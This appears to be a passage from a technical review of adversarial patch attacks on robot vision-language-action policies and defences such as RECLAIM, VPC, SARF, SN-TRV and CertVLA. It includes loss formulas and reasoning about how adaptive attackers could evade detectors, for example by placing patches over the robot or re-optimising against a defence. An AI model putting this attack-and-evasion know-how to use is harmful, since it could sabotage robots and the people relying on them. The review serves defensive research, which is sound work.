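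The attacks targeted SmolVLA and a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that used only the main camera. In the main tests, the patch appeared 3 or 10 times per episode, for ten frames each time. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Long, with 500 episodes for each main setting. "Always on" means the defence suppressed the feature in every frame, without waiting for the probe.

| Patch | $\pi_{0.5}$, no defence | $\pi_{0.5}$, defended | $\pi_{0.5}$, always on | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended | SmolVLA, always on |
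|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| 3 appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| 10 appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Always in view | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is clearly larger than chance would explain. Better detection would probably not help much, because success in the same setting was 29.2% when Horiba and colleagues told the system exactly when the patch was present. The weak point is the suppression. When the patch comes and goes, the robot also gets clean images that it can use to correct its course. When the patch stayed in view, as a sheet taped to a table normally would, the defence did not help.

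The method worked much better against an ordinary picture of a gripper. Ten appearances of this picture lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success to 4.4%, and the defence raised it to 33.6% using a probe trained on the picture. This may be because the picture acts mainly through one feature that the network already uses for grippers, while an optimised patch spreads its effect over many features, but Horiba and colleagues did not test this explanation.

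### False alarms, delay and the cost without a patch

| | RECLAIM | VPC | Detect and Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | No rate reported | 1.7% of clean frames on OpenVLA, 0.9% on $\pi_0$ | 0.4% to 0.7% of frames without a patch on $\pi_{0.5}$ |
| Attacked frames detected | No rate reported | 97.8% on OpenVLA, 93.8% on $\pi_0$ | 82% to 85% on $\pi_{0.5}$ |
| Change in success without a patch | −1.25 points | None on OpenVLA, −0.25 on $\pi_0$ | +0.2 on $\pi_{0.5}$, −4.8 on SmolVLA |
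| Added delay | 0.28 s per step on average | No figure reported | No figure reported |

RECLAIM's average loss in success is small, but the loss is larger on long tasks. With no patch, success on the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%. That is a difference of only 4 episodes out of 20, but success on Long also fell with harmless control patches, from 43% to 18% with shuffled pixels and from 53% to 28% with plain grey. RECLAIM's edits rarely overlapped these patches, so it must have altered other parts of the scene. A long task gives it more opportunities to damage something the robot needs.

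A false alarm does less harm with VPC, because it blocks only some tiles in a single frame. At the rate measured on Long, a full episode of 520 steps would produce about 12 false alarms, yet OpenVLA's success without a patch did not fall. VPC's AUROC also stayed at 0.905 or higher when the light and background changed. But AUROC measures only how well the detector's scores separate attacked frames from clean ones. New lighting could raise the scores of both kinds of frame and push many clean frames over a fixed threshold, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for these conditions.

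A knocked camera can also set off the alarm. VPC calculates the robot's expected position from the camera's old calibration, so a 5-degree rotation looks much like an attack (AUROC of about 0.95). The paper presents this as a useful way to notice that a camera has moved. But blocking tiles would not correct for a moved camera, so the operator would still need to find out what had set off the alarm.

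Wu and colleagues found that a robot recovers less often the longer a patch has been affecting it, so delay matters. RECLAIM's average delay is misleading because most steps take no longer than usual, but every twentieth step takes 5.9 seconds while the system searches for an edit that works. The other 19 steps take about 5 seconds together, so a robot would spend more than half its time waiting. A patch that appeared just after one search could also go untreated until the next.

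VPC can check every frame using only features the policy has already computed. It responds to an alarm more slowly, because it has to calculate gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and rerun the encoder for each tile it blocks. Detect and Suppress should add the least delay, since both the probe and the suppression are small calculations within the policy's normal run.

### What an attacker who knows the defence could do

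Only VPC has faced attackers who planned for it. In one test, the attacker added the mismatch score to UADA's objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} + \lambda D$$

With a small $\lambda$ the patch was effective but easy to detect, and raising $\lambda$ made it harder to detect but eventually no more harmful than random noise. A second attack, which tried to leave the robot's own features unchanged, had the same result. Both attacks were versions of UADA against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, so an attack with a different objective might find a better compromise between harm and detectability.

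The attacker could also place the patch over the robot, where it may be harder to detect. VPC still worked well when a patch was only one to three tiles from the robot, with AUROC scores above 0.90, but the paper reports no test with a patch on the robot. DRIFT's patch covers the gripper in the wrist camera's image. Robot-like features there would add nothing to the mismatch, and VPC never blocks tiles where it expects the robot. RECLAIM would probably have similar trouble, because it gives these tiles less weight and rejects regions that overlap the robot too much. Neither group tested its defence against DRIFT.

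The attackers in RECLAIM's tests did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could penalise attention on the patch, just as VPC's attacker penalised the mismatch. Doing so might not weaken the attack much, since removing the attention term from UPA-RFAS made almost no difference to its strength. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of 11 defences for a different kind of vision model, found that informed attackers could substantially bypass existing defences. Complex or partly random defences held up better, so the number of edits that RECLAIM compares may give it some protection.

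The probe in Detect and Suppress would be the easiest for an attacker to optimise against, because it is a single weighted sum. A patch may also evade it without being designed to. The probe trained on UADA patches fired on every frame with a random-noise patch, but on only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% with a black one. It seems to respond to noisy texture, which a smoother patch, such as one of DURA's natural-looking pictures, might not have.

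An attacker could also disturb how the policy perceives objects without affecting how it perceives the robot. The VPC paper acknowledges that its defence can't detect this, but suggests that such attacks may need detailed knowledge of the task and so transfer poorly. *One Patch, Many Policies* gives a reason to doubt that they transfer poorly, since a single pattern placed under different objects disrupted many tasks and five policies. It is not known whether that pattern also disturbs the robot's features enough for VPC to detect it. RECLAIM might find the pattern, but suppressing it safely could be difficult because the suspicious region would surround the object that the robot has to pick up.

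## Retraining the policy to ignore patches

A robot's owner can also train the policy's vision encoder to produce nearly the same features whether or not a patch is in view. The extra computation happens before deployment, so the defence does not delay the robot during operation. But it may protect only against patches similar to those used in training. OpenVLA became more resistant to three earlier attacks after training on EDPA patches, but it still failed 96.6% of episodes under a newer patch that targets its attention.

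### Moving patched features back

Xu and colleagues proposed this defence in October 2025, together with the EDPA attack. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and train another copy, $E$, to minimise

$$\alpha \, \|E(x) - E_0(x)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\, \|E(x') - E_0(x)\|^2$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $x'$ is the same image with a patch, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term keeps clean features where they were, so the rest of the policy can still use them without retraining. The second moves the patched features back to the clean ones.

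Xu and colleagues keep changing the patch during training, because an encoder trained on a single fixed patch could learn to ignore that pattern and remain vulnerable to all others. In each round, the attack improves the patch by one step and the encoder then trains on the result. Every 1,000 rounds, the patch restarts from random noise. The encoder trains on many patterns at different stages of optimisation, but none optimised for more than about 1,000 steps. The EDPA attack runs for up to 50,000 steps, which may be one reason the defence is incomplete.

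The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The defended robot still failed most of its tasks under every optimised patch. On the Long suite, it failed 91.2% of episodes under EDPA and 97.4% under UADA. But random patches became almost harmless. Retraining can't reveal what a patch hides, so most of the damage random patches did before must have come from the encoder's reaction to an unfamiliar pattern.

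Without a patch, the failure rate rose by an average of about 1.5 percentage points (the paper gives 1.6). Failures rose by about 4 points on Spatial and 5 on Object, but fell by 4 on Goal.

The loss also affects the tiles under the patch, so if the patch covers a bowl, training rewards the encoder for producing a bowl's features from an image in which the bowl is hidden. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder. Their training data did not include object positions, so they could not always avoid covering something important.

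### SARF and the attention-hijacking patch

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that a defence should protect where the policy directs its attention in an image, as well as how it represents the whole image. They designed a patch, AGSD, to exploit weaknesses in this attention and a training method, SARF, to correct them.

AGSD mainly increases the average attention that the patch receives:

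$$\frac{1}{|Q|\,|K|} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{k \in K} A_{q,k}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of tokens that determine the robot's action, $K$ is the set of image tiles under the patch, and $A_{q,k}$ is the attention from token $q$ to tile $k$. Each token has a fixed total of attention, so more attention to the patch leaves less for the gripper and the objects. Two further terms, similar to EDPA's, push patched features away from clean ones and change how well the image matches the instruction.

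AGSD made OpenVLA fail every episode. Its average failure rates were 97.7% on OpenVLA-OFT and 62.6% on $\pi_0$, compared with about 20% for random patches on both. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as transfer between architectures, but they also show patches optimised for OpenVLA-OFT, so it is unclear how much of the effect is transfer.

SARF uses two copies of the policy. A frozen "teacher" sees the clean image, while a "student" sees a disturbed one and learns to match the teacher. Only the student's vision encoder changes. The training loss combines three terms:

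- Feature anchoring: each tile's features should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- Attention correction: the action tokens should spread their attention over the image as they do in the teacher. This term has the largest weight.
- Geometric consistency: the similarities between pairs of tiles should match the teacher's. The tiles that the instruction's words attend to count most. If both tiles in a pair receive three times as much attention as those in another pair, the first pair counts 81 times as much.

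In simulation, SARF reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate under UADA, UPA and EDPA to between 26% and 27.4%, compared with 23.5% without a patch. When Zhang and colleagues re-optimised AGSD against the retrained policy, the failure rate was only 28.6%. On Long, it was 56.8%, about 10 points higher than without a patch.

The comparison with Xu and colleagues' method probably overstates SARF's advantage against EDPA patches. Apart from the AGSD results, the figures for the older method are identical to those Xu and colleagues published, so they appear to come from a separate experiment. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports much better results for the older method. With it, OpenVLA failed 39.6% of Goal episodes under EDPA, compared with 73.9% in the earlier paper. SARF's failure rate was 25.4% in both papers, so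 its lead shrinks from 48.5 percentage points to about 14. Against AGSD, the gap remained large, with failure rates on Goal of 97.2% for the older method and 27.0% for SARF.

Attention correction seems to be the most important part of SARF. Without it, the failure rate on Spatial under AGSD rose from 17.0% to 87.5%. But this version failed 44.6% of episodes with a random patch, more than the undefended policy's 35.8%. Xu and colleagues' method had no attention term either, yet it reduced failures with a random patch to 19.4% on the same suite. The ablation result may therefore be partly due to SARF's other two terms working badly on their own, as well as to the importance of correcting attention.

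### Trials on a PiPER arm

Zhang and colleagues then tested a printed AGSD patch on a PiPER, a tabletop robot arm. They ran 100 trials per task and condition, varying object positions, camera viewpoints and distances. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | No patch, undefended | Patch, undefended | Patch, EDPA fine-tuning | Patch, SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79% | 32% | 51% | 74% |
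| Open a drawer | 71% | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| Stack | 66% | 14% | 29% | 58% |
| Average | 72.0% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% |

SARF recovered 42 of the 49 percentage points lost to the patch, and the older method recovered about 18. With 300 trials per condition, chance can't explain these differences. However, all three policies faced the same printed patch, so the trials don't show how SARF would perform against a patch optimised to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues also give no success rates for a printed random patch. They give none for the SARF-trained robot without a patch either, so any loss of ordinary performance on the real robot is unknown.

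### VLAGuard: the same defence with one more term

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) extends SARF and is not an independent confirmation of it. Yin and Zhang both wrote the SARF paper too, which was posted in the same month. Their attack, VASA, is AGSD with an added preference for smooth patterns, and its simulated failure rates on all three policies are identical to AGSD's. Their defence, APFT, is SARF with a fourth term, which trains the student's attention to move from one moment to the next as the teacher's does.

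The new term slightly reduced the average failure rate under a re-optimised patch, from 28.6% to 25.9%. In the PiPER trials, which covered five tasks, success averaged 71.6% without a patch, 23.0% with one, 40.6% after EDPA fine-tuning and 67.4% with APFT. The paper reports 2,000 trials, but some may overlap with SARF's, because both papers report the same success rates on the stacking task for the three conditions other than the new defence. The protocol included normal and dim light, but Yin and Zhang do not report the results separately.

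Some of VLAGuard's comparison figures also look unreliable. It lists a 54.0% failure rate for EDPA fine-tuning on Long under EDPA patches, but Xu and colleagues measured 91.2%. The SARF paper reports 54.0% as SARF's own result in that test.

### Reusing a defence on another task

Fine-tuning against patches takes time, and a developer may have a separate policy for each group of tasks. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, posted in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a defence learned on some tasks could protect a policy trained for others. Their method, SN-TRV, treats the defence as a change in the encoder's weights:

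$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{robust}} - \theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i^{\text{robust}}$ are the weights for task group $i$ before and after adversarial fine-tuning. A developer can add $\Delta_i$ to another policy's encoder without any further training, provided that the two encoders have the same design and started from the same weights.

Combining several updates is harder than it looks. The average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the arrows themselves. If both have length 1 and meet at a right angle, the average has length 0.71. The updates learned on Spatial and Object were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. Their lengths averaged 10.6, but the length of their average was only 7.8. SN-TRV keeps the direction of the average $\bar{\Delta}$ and restores the typical length $r$ of the original updates:

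$$\Delta_{\text{SN}} = \frac{r}{\|\bar{\Delta}\|}\,\bar{\Delta}$$

In this case, it made the average about 1.35 times as long. Doubling the average instead made the policies less robust and lowered their success rate without a patch from 97.2% to 86.4% on Goal and from 93.2% to 76.8% on Long.

The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT with an EDPA patch in each of its two camera views. The table shows success rates on two suites that were not used for retraining. The "fixed" patches were optimised against the undefended policy, and the "adaptive" patches against the policy being tested.

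| Defence | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update only | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the suite itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

Even a single borrowed update restored most of the success lost to fixed patches, which means that much of what the encoder learns does not depend on the task. Rescaling the averaged update to restore its length also helped considerably. But tests with fixed patches can overstate how well a defence works. On the Long suite, re-optimising the patch cut SN-TRV's success from 79.4% to 46.6%. Fine-tuning on Long itself led to a similar drop, so the weakness comes more from the fine-tuning defence than from borrowing its updates.

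SN-TRV also lowered some policies' success rates when no patch was present, from 79.2% to 74.4% for OpenVLA on Goal and from 81.0% to 75.8% for $\pi_0$ on Long.

Zhang and colleagues ran physical tests of printed EDPA patches on four tasks, using $\pi_0$ on a PiPER arm with two cameras. For each task, they took the defence from two of the other tasks. Average success fell from 68.0% without a patch to 20.3% with one. SN-TRV raised it to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from fine-tuning on the task itself.

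A single borrowed update reached only 27.5% on the real robot, so the large benefit seen in simulation did not carry over. The attack removed 70% of $\pi_0$'s successes on the real arm, compared with 47% on Goal and 60% on Long in simulation. This is surprising because printing usually weakens a patch. The results include no printed random patch, which could have helped explain the stronger effect.

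### Known patches and new ones

Training on one kind of patch can protect a policy against another, but the extent of this protection is hard to predict. EDPA fine-tuning helped OpenVLA against UPA and UADA, which attack actions instead of features, but gave it almost no protection against AGSD. SN-TRV had the same weakness when it used updates from EDPA fine-tuning. OpenVLA's success under AGSD was then 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long, compared with 71.8% and 43.2% when SN-TRV used updates from SARF.

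SARF's broader protection could come from its attention term or from the patches it trained on. AGSD contains terms similar to those in the older EDPA attack, so training a policy on AGSD patches would also partly train it against EDPA. Training with Xu and colleagues' loss on AGSD patches, and with SARF's loss on EDPA patches, would separate the two explanations.

SARF's adaptive test also covers only one attack objective. The attacker re-optimised the patch with the original AGSD objective, which mainly aims to capture attention, and SARF trains the policy to resist that. An attacker could choose a different goal. TAPDreamer disabled a world action model with an objective that had no attention term, and removing the attention term from UPA-RFAS barely weakened it. A UADA patch re-optimised against SARF would therefore be a more demanding test. Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks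 by third parties as future work.

These experiments also leave out attacks that give the encoder quite different input, such as DRIFT's sticker on the gripper, a sheet under the target object, or an adversarial texture on the object itself. It is also unclear how to apply SARF to flow-matching policies. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on OpenVLA, and note that applying it to other designs would first require finding the equivalent attention pathway.

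### Why general robustness training is not enough evidence

Other training methods prepare policies for blurred images, shifted cameras and similar disturbances. Guo and colleagues trained policies to choose the same actions for clean and disturbed inputs, using an algorithm that kept selecting the most harmful type of disturbance. Over their 17 disturbances, this raised success by 12.6 percentage points on $\pi_0$ and 10.4 on OpenVLA. The method's adversarial training alters the recorded actions, not the pixels of a patch. None of the 17 disturbances was an optimised patch, so these gains don't directly measure robustness to patch attacks.

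In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) train first on increasingly severe disturbances and then on clean data. Their results show that visual robustness can be specific to the disturbances used in training. Under the same heavy image noise, OpenVLA succeeded 60.9% of the time after Guo and colleagues' training but only 1.0% after STRONG-VLA training. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the stronger noise in Guo and colleagues' training. On types of visual disturbance left out of STRONG-VLA training, OpenVLA's average success hardly changed, from 68.56% to 68.63%.

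Their training included a small patch of random noise, and success with that patch in view rose from 50.25% to 57.75% on OpenVLA and from 92.5% to 95.25% on OpenVLA-OFT. But resistance to a random patch is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker, because such a patch barely affected OpenVLA-OFT even before retraining, while optimised patches that look similar can make it fail most of its tasks.

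Robustness training can also weaken abilities that the test doesn't measure. Watanabe and colleagues found that training a policy on varied colours led it to largely ignore colour. A retrained policy therefore needs to be tested both on patch-free tasks that depend on fine visual detail and with patches optimised against its new weights.

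## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A defence that withstands every patch in a test may still fail against a new one. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a case in image classification where a new attack cut the accuracy of a leading defence to 14%. A certificate is a proof that no patch within stated limits, such as a maximum size, can change the result by more than a stated amount. It covers untested patches within those limits, including any designed by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

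### Letting small crops vote

In block smoothing, Levine and Feizi run a classifier on every small square crop of an image. Each crop votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch can only influence the crops that overlap it. If the patch is $m$ pixels wide, the crops are $s$ pixels wide and the image measures $h \times w$, the share of affected crops is

$$\Delta = \frac{(m+s-1)^2}{hw}$$

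For a 50-pixel patch and 50-pixel crops in a 224-pixel image, this is $(50+50-1)^2/224^2$, or about 20%.

At worst, the attacker moves every vote the patch can affect from the winning label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by about 39 percentage points. If 65% of the crops vote "banana" and 20% vote "toaster", no 50-pixel patch can change the result. If "banana" gets only 55% and "toaster" still gets 20%, the proof fails, although a successful patch may not exist.

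Small crops contain little information, so this protection reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Levine and Feizi's method classified only 44.6% of images correctly without an attack and certified 13.9% against a 42-pixel patch.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides one region of the image at a time, using enough overlapping masks that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If one mask leads to a different label from the others, the system adds each of the masks to that masked image in turn. A second mask should not change the label if the first already hid the patch. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it and the label should change. The system therefore accepts the different label only if it stays the same under every second mask.

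The proof applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. For a patch covering 2% of the image, this was true of 62.1% of ImageNet images, and accuracy without an attack was 83.9%.

### From labels to movements

Checking whether two outputs match is simple for labels but harder for movements, because two good movements are rarely identical. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by sorting a model's outputs into classes, such as commands for a service robot. This may work for choosing between "fetch the cup" and "stop", but not for deciding how far to move the hand.

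Another option is to take the median of the movements predicted from the crops. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), a paper about corrupted training data, notes that changing a single value can shift an average by any amount, whereas shifting a median that freely requires changing half the values. If the attacker controls 20% of the crops, the median could move to about the 30th or 70th percentile of the clean values. This limit is only useful if the crops largely agree, and they may not, because a crop that shows only the gripper doesn't show where the bowl is.

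In a closed loop, a step-by-step guarantee that fails at even one step may no longer ensure anything useful about the final result (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*). OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time, so a 520-step episode requires 65 queries to the policy. If each query passed a check 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 65 would pass in only 52% of episodes.

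Kumar and colleagues add noise to each observation and certify the total reward directly. In two simple games, the guaranteed average score was higher than undefended agents scored under a practical attack. But their proof assumes a limit on the total size of the attacker's changes to the observations, which suits faint noise better than a patch that can take any colour.

### How CertVLA checks a movement

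*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) adapted double masking to VLA policies. Hui Lu also led development of the UPA-RFAS attack.

For each mask $i$, the policy predicts a chunk of actions, $A_i$. CertVLA then adds each second mask $j$ to get another prediction, $A_{i,j}$. The distance $d$ between $A_i$ and $A_{i,j}$ is essentially Wang and colleagues' normalised action discrepancy, averaged over all components of the actions to be executed.

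Hiding a bowl naturally changes the action more than hiding bare table, so CertVLA divides each distance by the normal variation for that pair of masks:

$$z_{i,j} = \frac{d(A_{i,j}, A_i)}{Q_{i,j} + \epsilon}$$

$Q_{i,j}$ is the 95th percentile of the distances in clean episodes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose $Q$ is 1% for a pair of masks over the table and 10% for a pair that hides the bowl. A distance of 5% then scores 5 for the table pair and 0.5 for the bowl pair.

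A query passes if at least one first mask has scores no higher than a threshold $\tau$ with every second mask. In this invented example, $\tau$ is 1.5 and the patch lies under mask B:

| First mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

When A or C is the first mask, the patch still influences the action until B hides it, so the scores jump. Only row B passes, and the robot executes the action predicted with only mask B applied.

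To set $\tau$, the defender runs a separate set of clean episodes and gives each one the score

$$S = \max_{\text{queries}} \; \min_i \; \max_j \; z_{i,j}$$

An episode's score is the lowest threshold at which every query in the episode would pass. The defender sorts the scores of $n$ clean episodes and sets $\tau$ to the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 episodes and $\alpha = 0.5$, that is the 50th score. A new clean episode from the same conditions then passes with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

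Lu, Peng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ for all their main results, so the calibration guarantees only that at least half of clean episodes will pass. A smaller $\alpha$ would let more of them pass, but would raise $\tau$ and allow larger deviations.

### What a certified episode guarantees

Suppose the row for mask $i$ passes. Whatever the patch looks like, some second mask $j$ hides it completely, so $A_{i,j}$ is predicted from an image in which none of the patch is visible. Because the row passed, the executed action $A_i$ is within $\tau(Q_{i,j}+\epsilon)$ of that clean prediction. If every query passes, this bound holds throughout the episode, even if the patch moves between queries.

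The certificate guarantees that each executed chunk of actions stays close to what the policy would have chosen from the same robot position with the attacked region hidden. It does not guarantee that the robot completes its task. To guarantee that, Lu, Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that every run whose actions stay this close to the masked predictions succeeds, which is much of what a robot's owner would want proved. The certificate doesn't cover physical safety either, since a policy can hit something without any attack.

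The guarantee's usefulness also depends on the size of the tolerance, which the main paper doesn't convert into centimetres or gripper movements. Because $d$ is an average, it can stay small despite a serious error in one component. For a chunk of eight actions with seven components each, fully reversing the gripper in one action adds only 1/56, or 1.8%, to the distance. DRIFT made $\pi_0$ fail with an average deviation of 8.5%, so a tolerance near that level might allow a successful attack.

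### Does the patch fit under a mask?

The guarantee needs a mask large enough to cover the whole patch. If masks of width $M$ are $s$ pixels apart, the widest patch they can always cover is

$$P = M - s + 1$$

The table applies Xiang and colleagues' sizing rule to an 8 × 8 grid of masks on a 224-pixel image.

| Patch width | Example | Mask width needed | Share of image one mask hides |
|---|---|---|---|
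| 38 pixels | Limit in some of CertVLA's sensitivity tests | 61 pixels | 7% |
| 50 pixels | EDPA | 71 pixels | 10% |
| 64 pixels | DRIFT against $\pi_{0.5}$ | 84 pixels | 14% |
| 81 pixels | TAPDreamer | 98 pixels | 19% |

The defender has to choose the maximum patch size in advance, and a printed patch may exceed it in the camera image. A sheet on the table looks twice as wide each time the wrist camera's distance from it halves. The 25 cm sheet in *One Patch, Many Policies* lies under the object the robot reaches for, so it could become larger than the mask just before the grasp.

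The proof also covers only one attacked region per view. Xiang and colleagues extended their method to two patches by using every combination of two masks. But certified accuracy on a sample of ImageNet images was 45.8% for two patches, compared with 63.2% for one patch of the same total area. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, found that several earlier defences for classifiers lost significant accuracy as the number of patches rose from one to four.

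Everything outside the region must also be identical to the clean image. A coloured spotlight breaks this condition, and so could a bright patch that made the camera adjust its exposure.

### Do the masks cover every position?

For a single image, the defender can check geometrically that at least one mask covers the whole patch. With 71-pixel masks placed every 22 pixels, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 70 and the second covers 22 to 92. A 50-pixel patch that starts at pixel 21 ends at pixel 70, inside the first mask. If it starts one pixel later, it ends at pixel 71, inside the second.

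Using two cameras makes a patch harder to mask because it can appear in a different place in each image. With 64 possible positions in each view, hiding it in both at once could require up to 4,096 (64 × 64) combinations. The main CertVLA paper does not explain how it pairs mask positions across the two views, although its proof requires one mask setting to remove the whole attack.

### Does the policy work with part of its view hidden?

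The guarantee of consistent actions does not depend on this premise, but the robot's usefulness does. If the patch lies beside a bowl, the mask that removes the patch may also hide the bowl. The certificate would then show only that the robot acts much as it would if it couldn't see the bowl.

*LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies with other objects placed in front of the ones the robot needed. Using only the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95.75% to 47.95% and $\pi_{0.5}$'s from 90% to 40.55%. This is a harder test than most masks would be, because the researchers chose positions that hid something important. Adding an unobstructed view from a wrist camera raised success in these scenes by 22 to 46 percentage points, depending on the policy.

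CertVLA's own sensitivity tests showed the same pattern. With the number of masks fixed, larger masks lowered both task success and certification, and the drop was larger for OpenVLA-OFT than for $\pi_0$. Lu, Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned the original OpenVLA on images with two masks.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

The table shows results on LIBERO under existing patch attacks and Tex3D's adversarial object textures. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and every query passed.

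| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These are the highest success rates under patch attack of any defence described here for OpenVLA, but the main paper gives no simulated results without an attack or without the defence. OpenVLA normally completes only about 76% of these tasks, so the extra fine-tuning probably improved the policy's general performance as well as its resistance to patches.

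The certified rates are also weaker evidence than "certified" suggests. Xiang and colleagues' 62.1% is a minimum for any patch of the stated size, but only on the images they tested. CertVLA's figures are the shares of episodes that passed under particular attacks, so a different patch could lower them.

In the three-mask example, row B gives the same scores with or without the patch, because mask B hides it. But calibration requires only that some row passes, which need not be row B. An attacker could therefore place the patch where hiding it disrupts the policy, such as next to the target object. Row B would then fail, and the query might not be certified.

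On a real Piper arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed a pick-and-place task in 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. With CertVLA on, it succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with the patch, and 3 of those were certified. A defence with no effect would do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time, so the trials are weak evidence of how well CertVLA works on a real robot. There is no result for the defended robot without a patch.

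### Computing cost and failed checks

CertVLA runs the policy once without masks, once for each first mask it tries, and once for each second mask it adds. With $K$ masks, a query takes $K+2$ runs if the first row (one first mask with every second mask) passes, and at most $K^2+K+1$. One of the sensitivity tests uses 64 masks, which means 66 to 4,161 runs. At OpenVLA's usual speed of about six runs a second, one decision would take between 11 seconds and nearly 12 minutes. Running many masked images in parallel would shorten this. The system can also save runs by abandoning a row as soon as one score exceeds $\tau$. The main paper reports no running times.

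*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defends classifiers with less computation, using only one round of masks, and certified up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser. But it counts how many masks lead to each label, so it can't be applied directly to movements.

When no row passes, CertVLA executes the action from the row with the lowest score so far and marks the whole episode as uncertified. Because the system abandons failing rows early, that score may come from only a few of the second masks, and the chosen action may be far from any clean prediction. Stopping the robot instead would avoid executing an unchecked action, but it would let an attacker halt the robot by making the check fail.

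A policy trained to recover might be a better fallback. Wu and colleagues trained extra weights for OpenVLA-OFT on states that the robot had reached under attack, with the patch still in view. On LIBERO-Long, this raised the success rate from 7.7% to 47.4% when the new weights took over one chunk after the patch took effect, but a longer delay made the benefit much smaller. This fallback would have no guarantee, and it would help only if CertVLA detected the failed check quickly enough.
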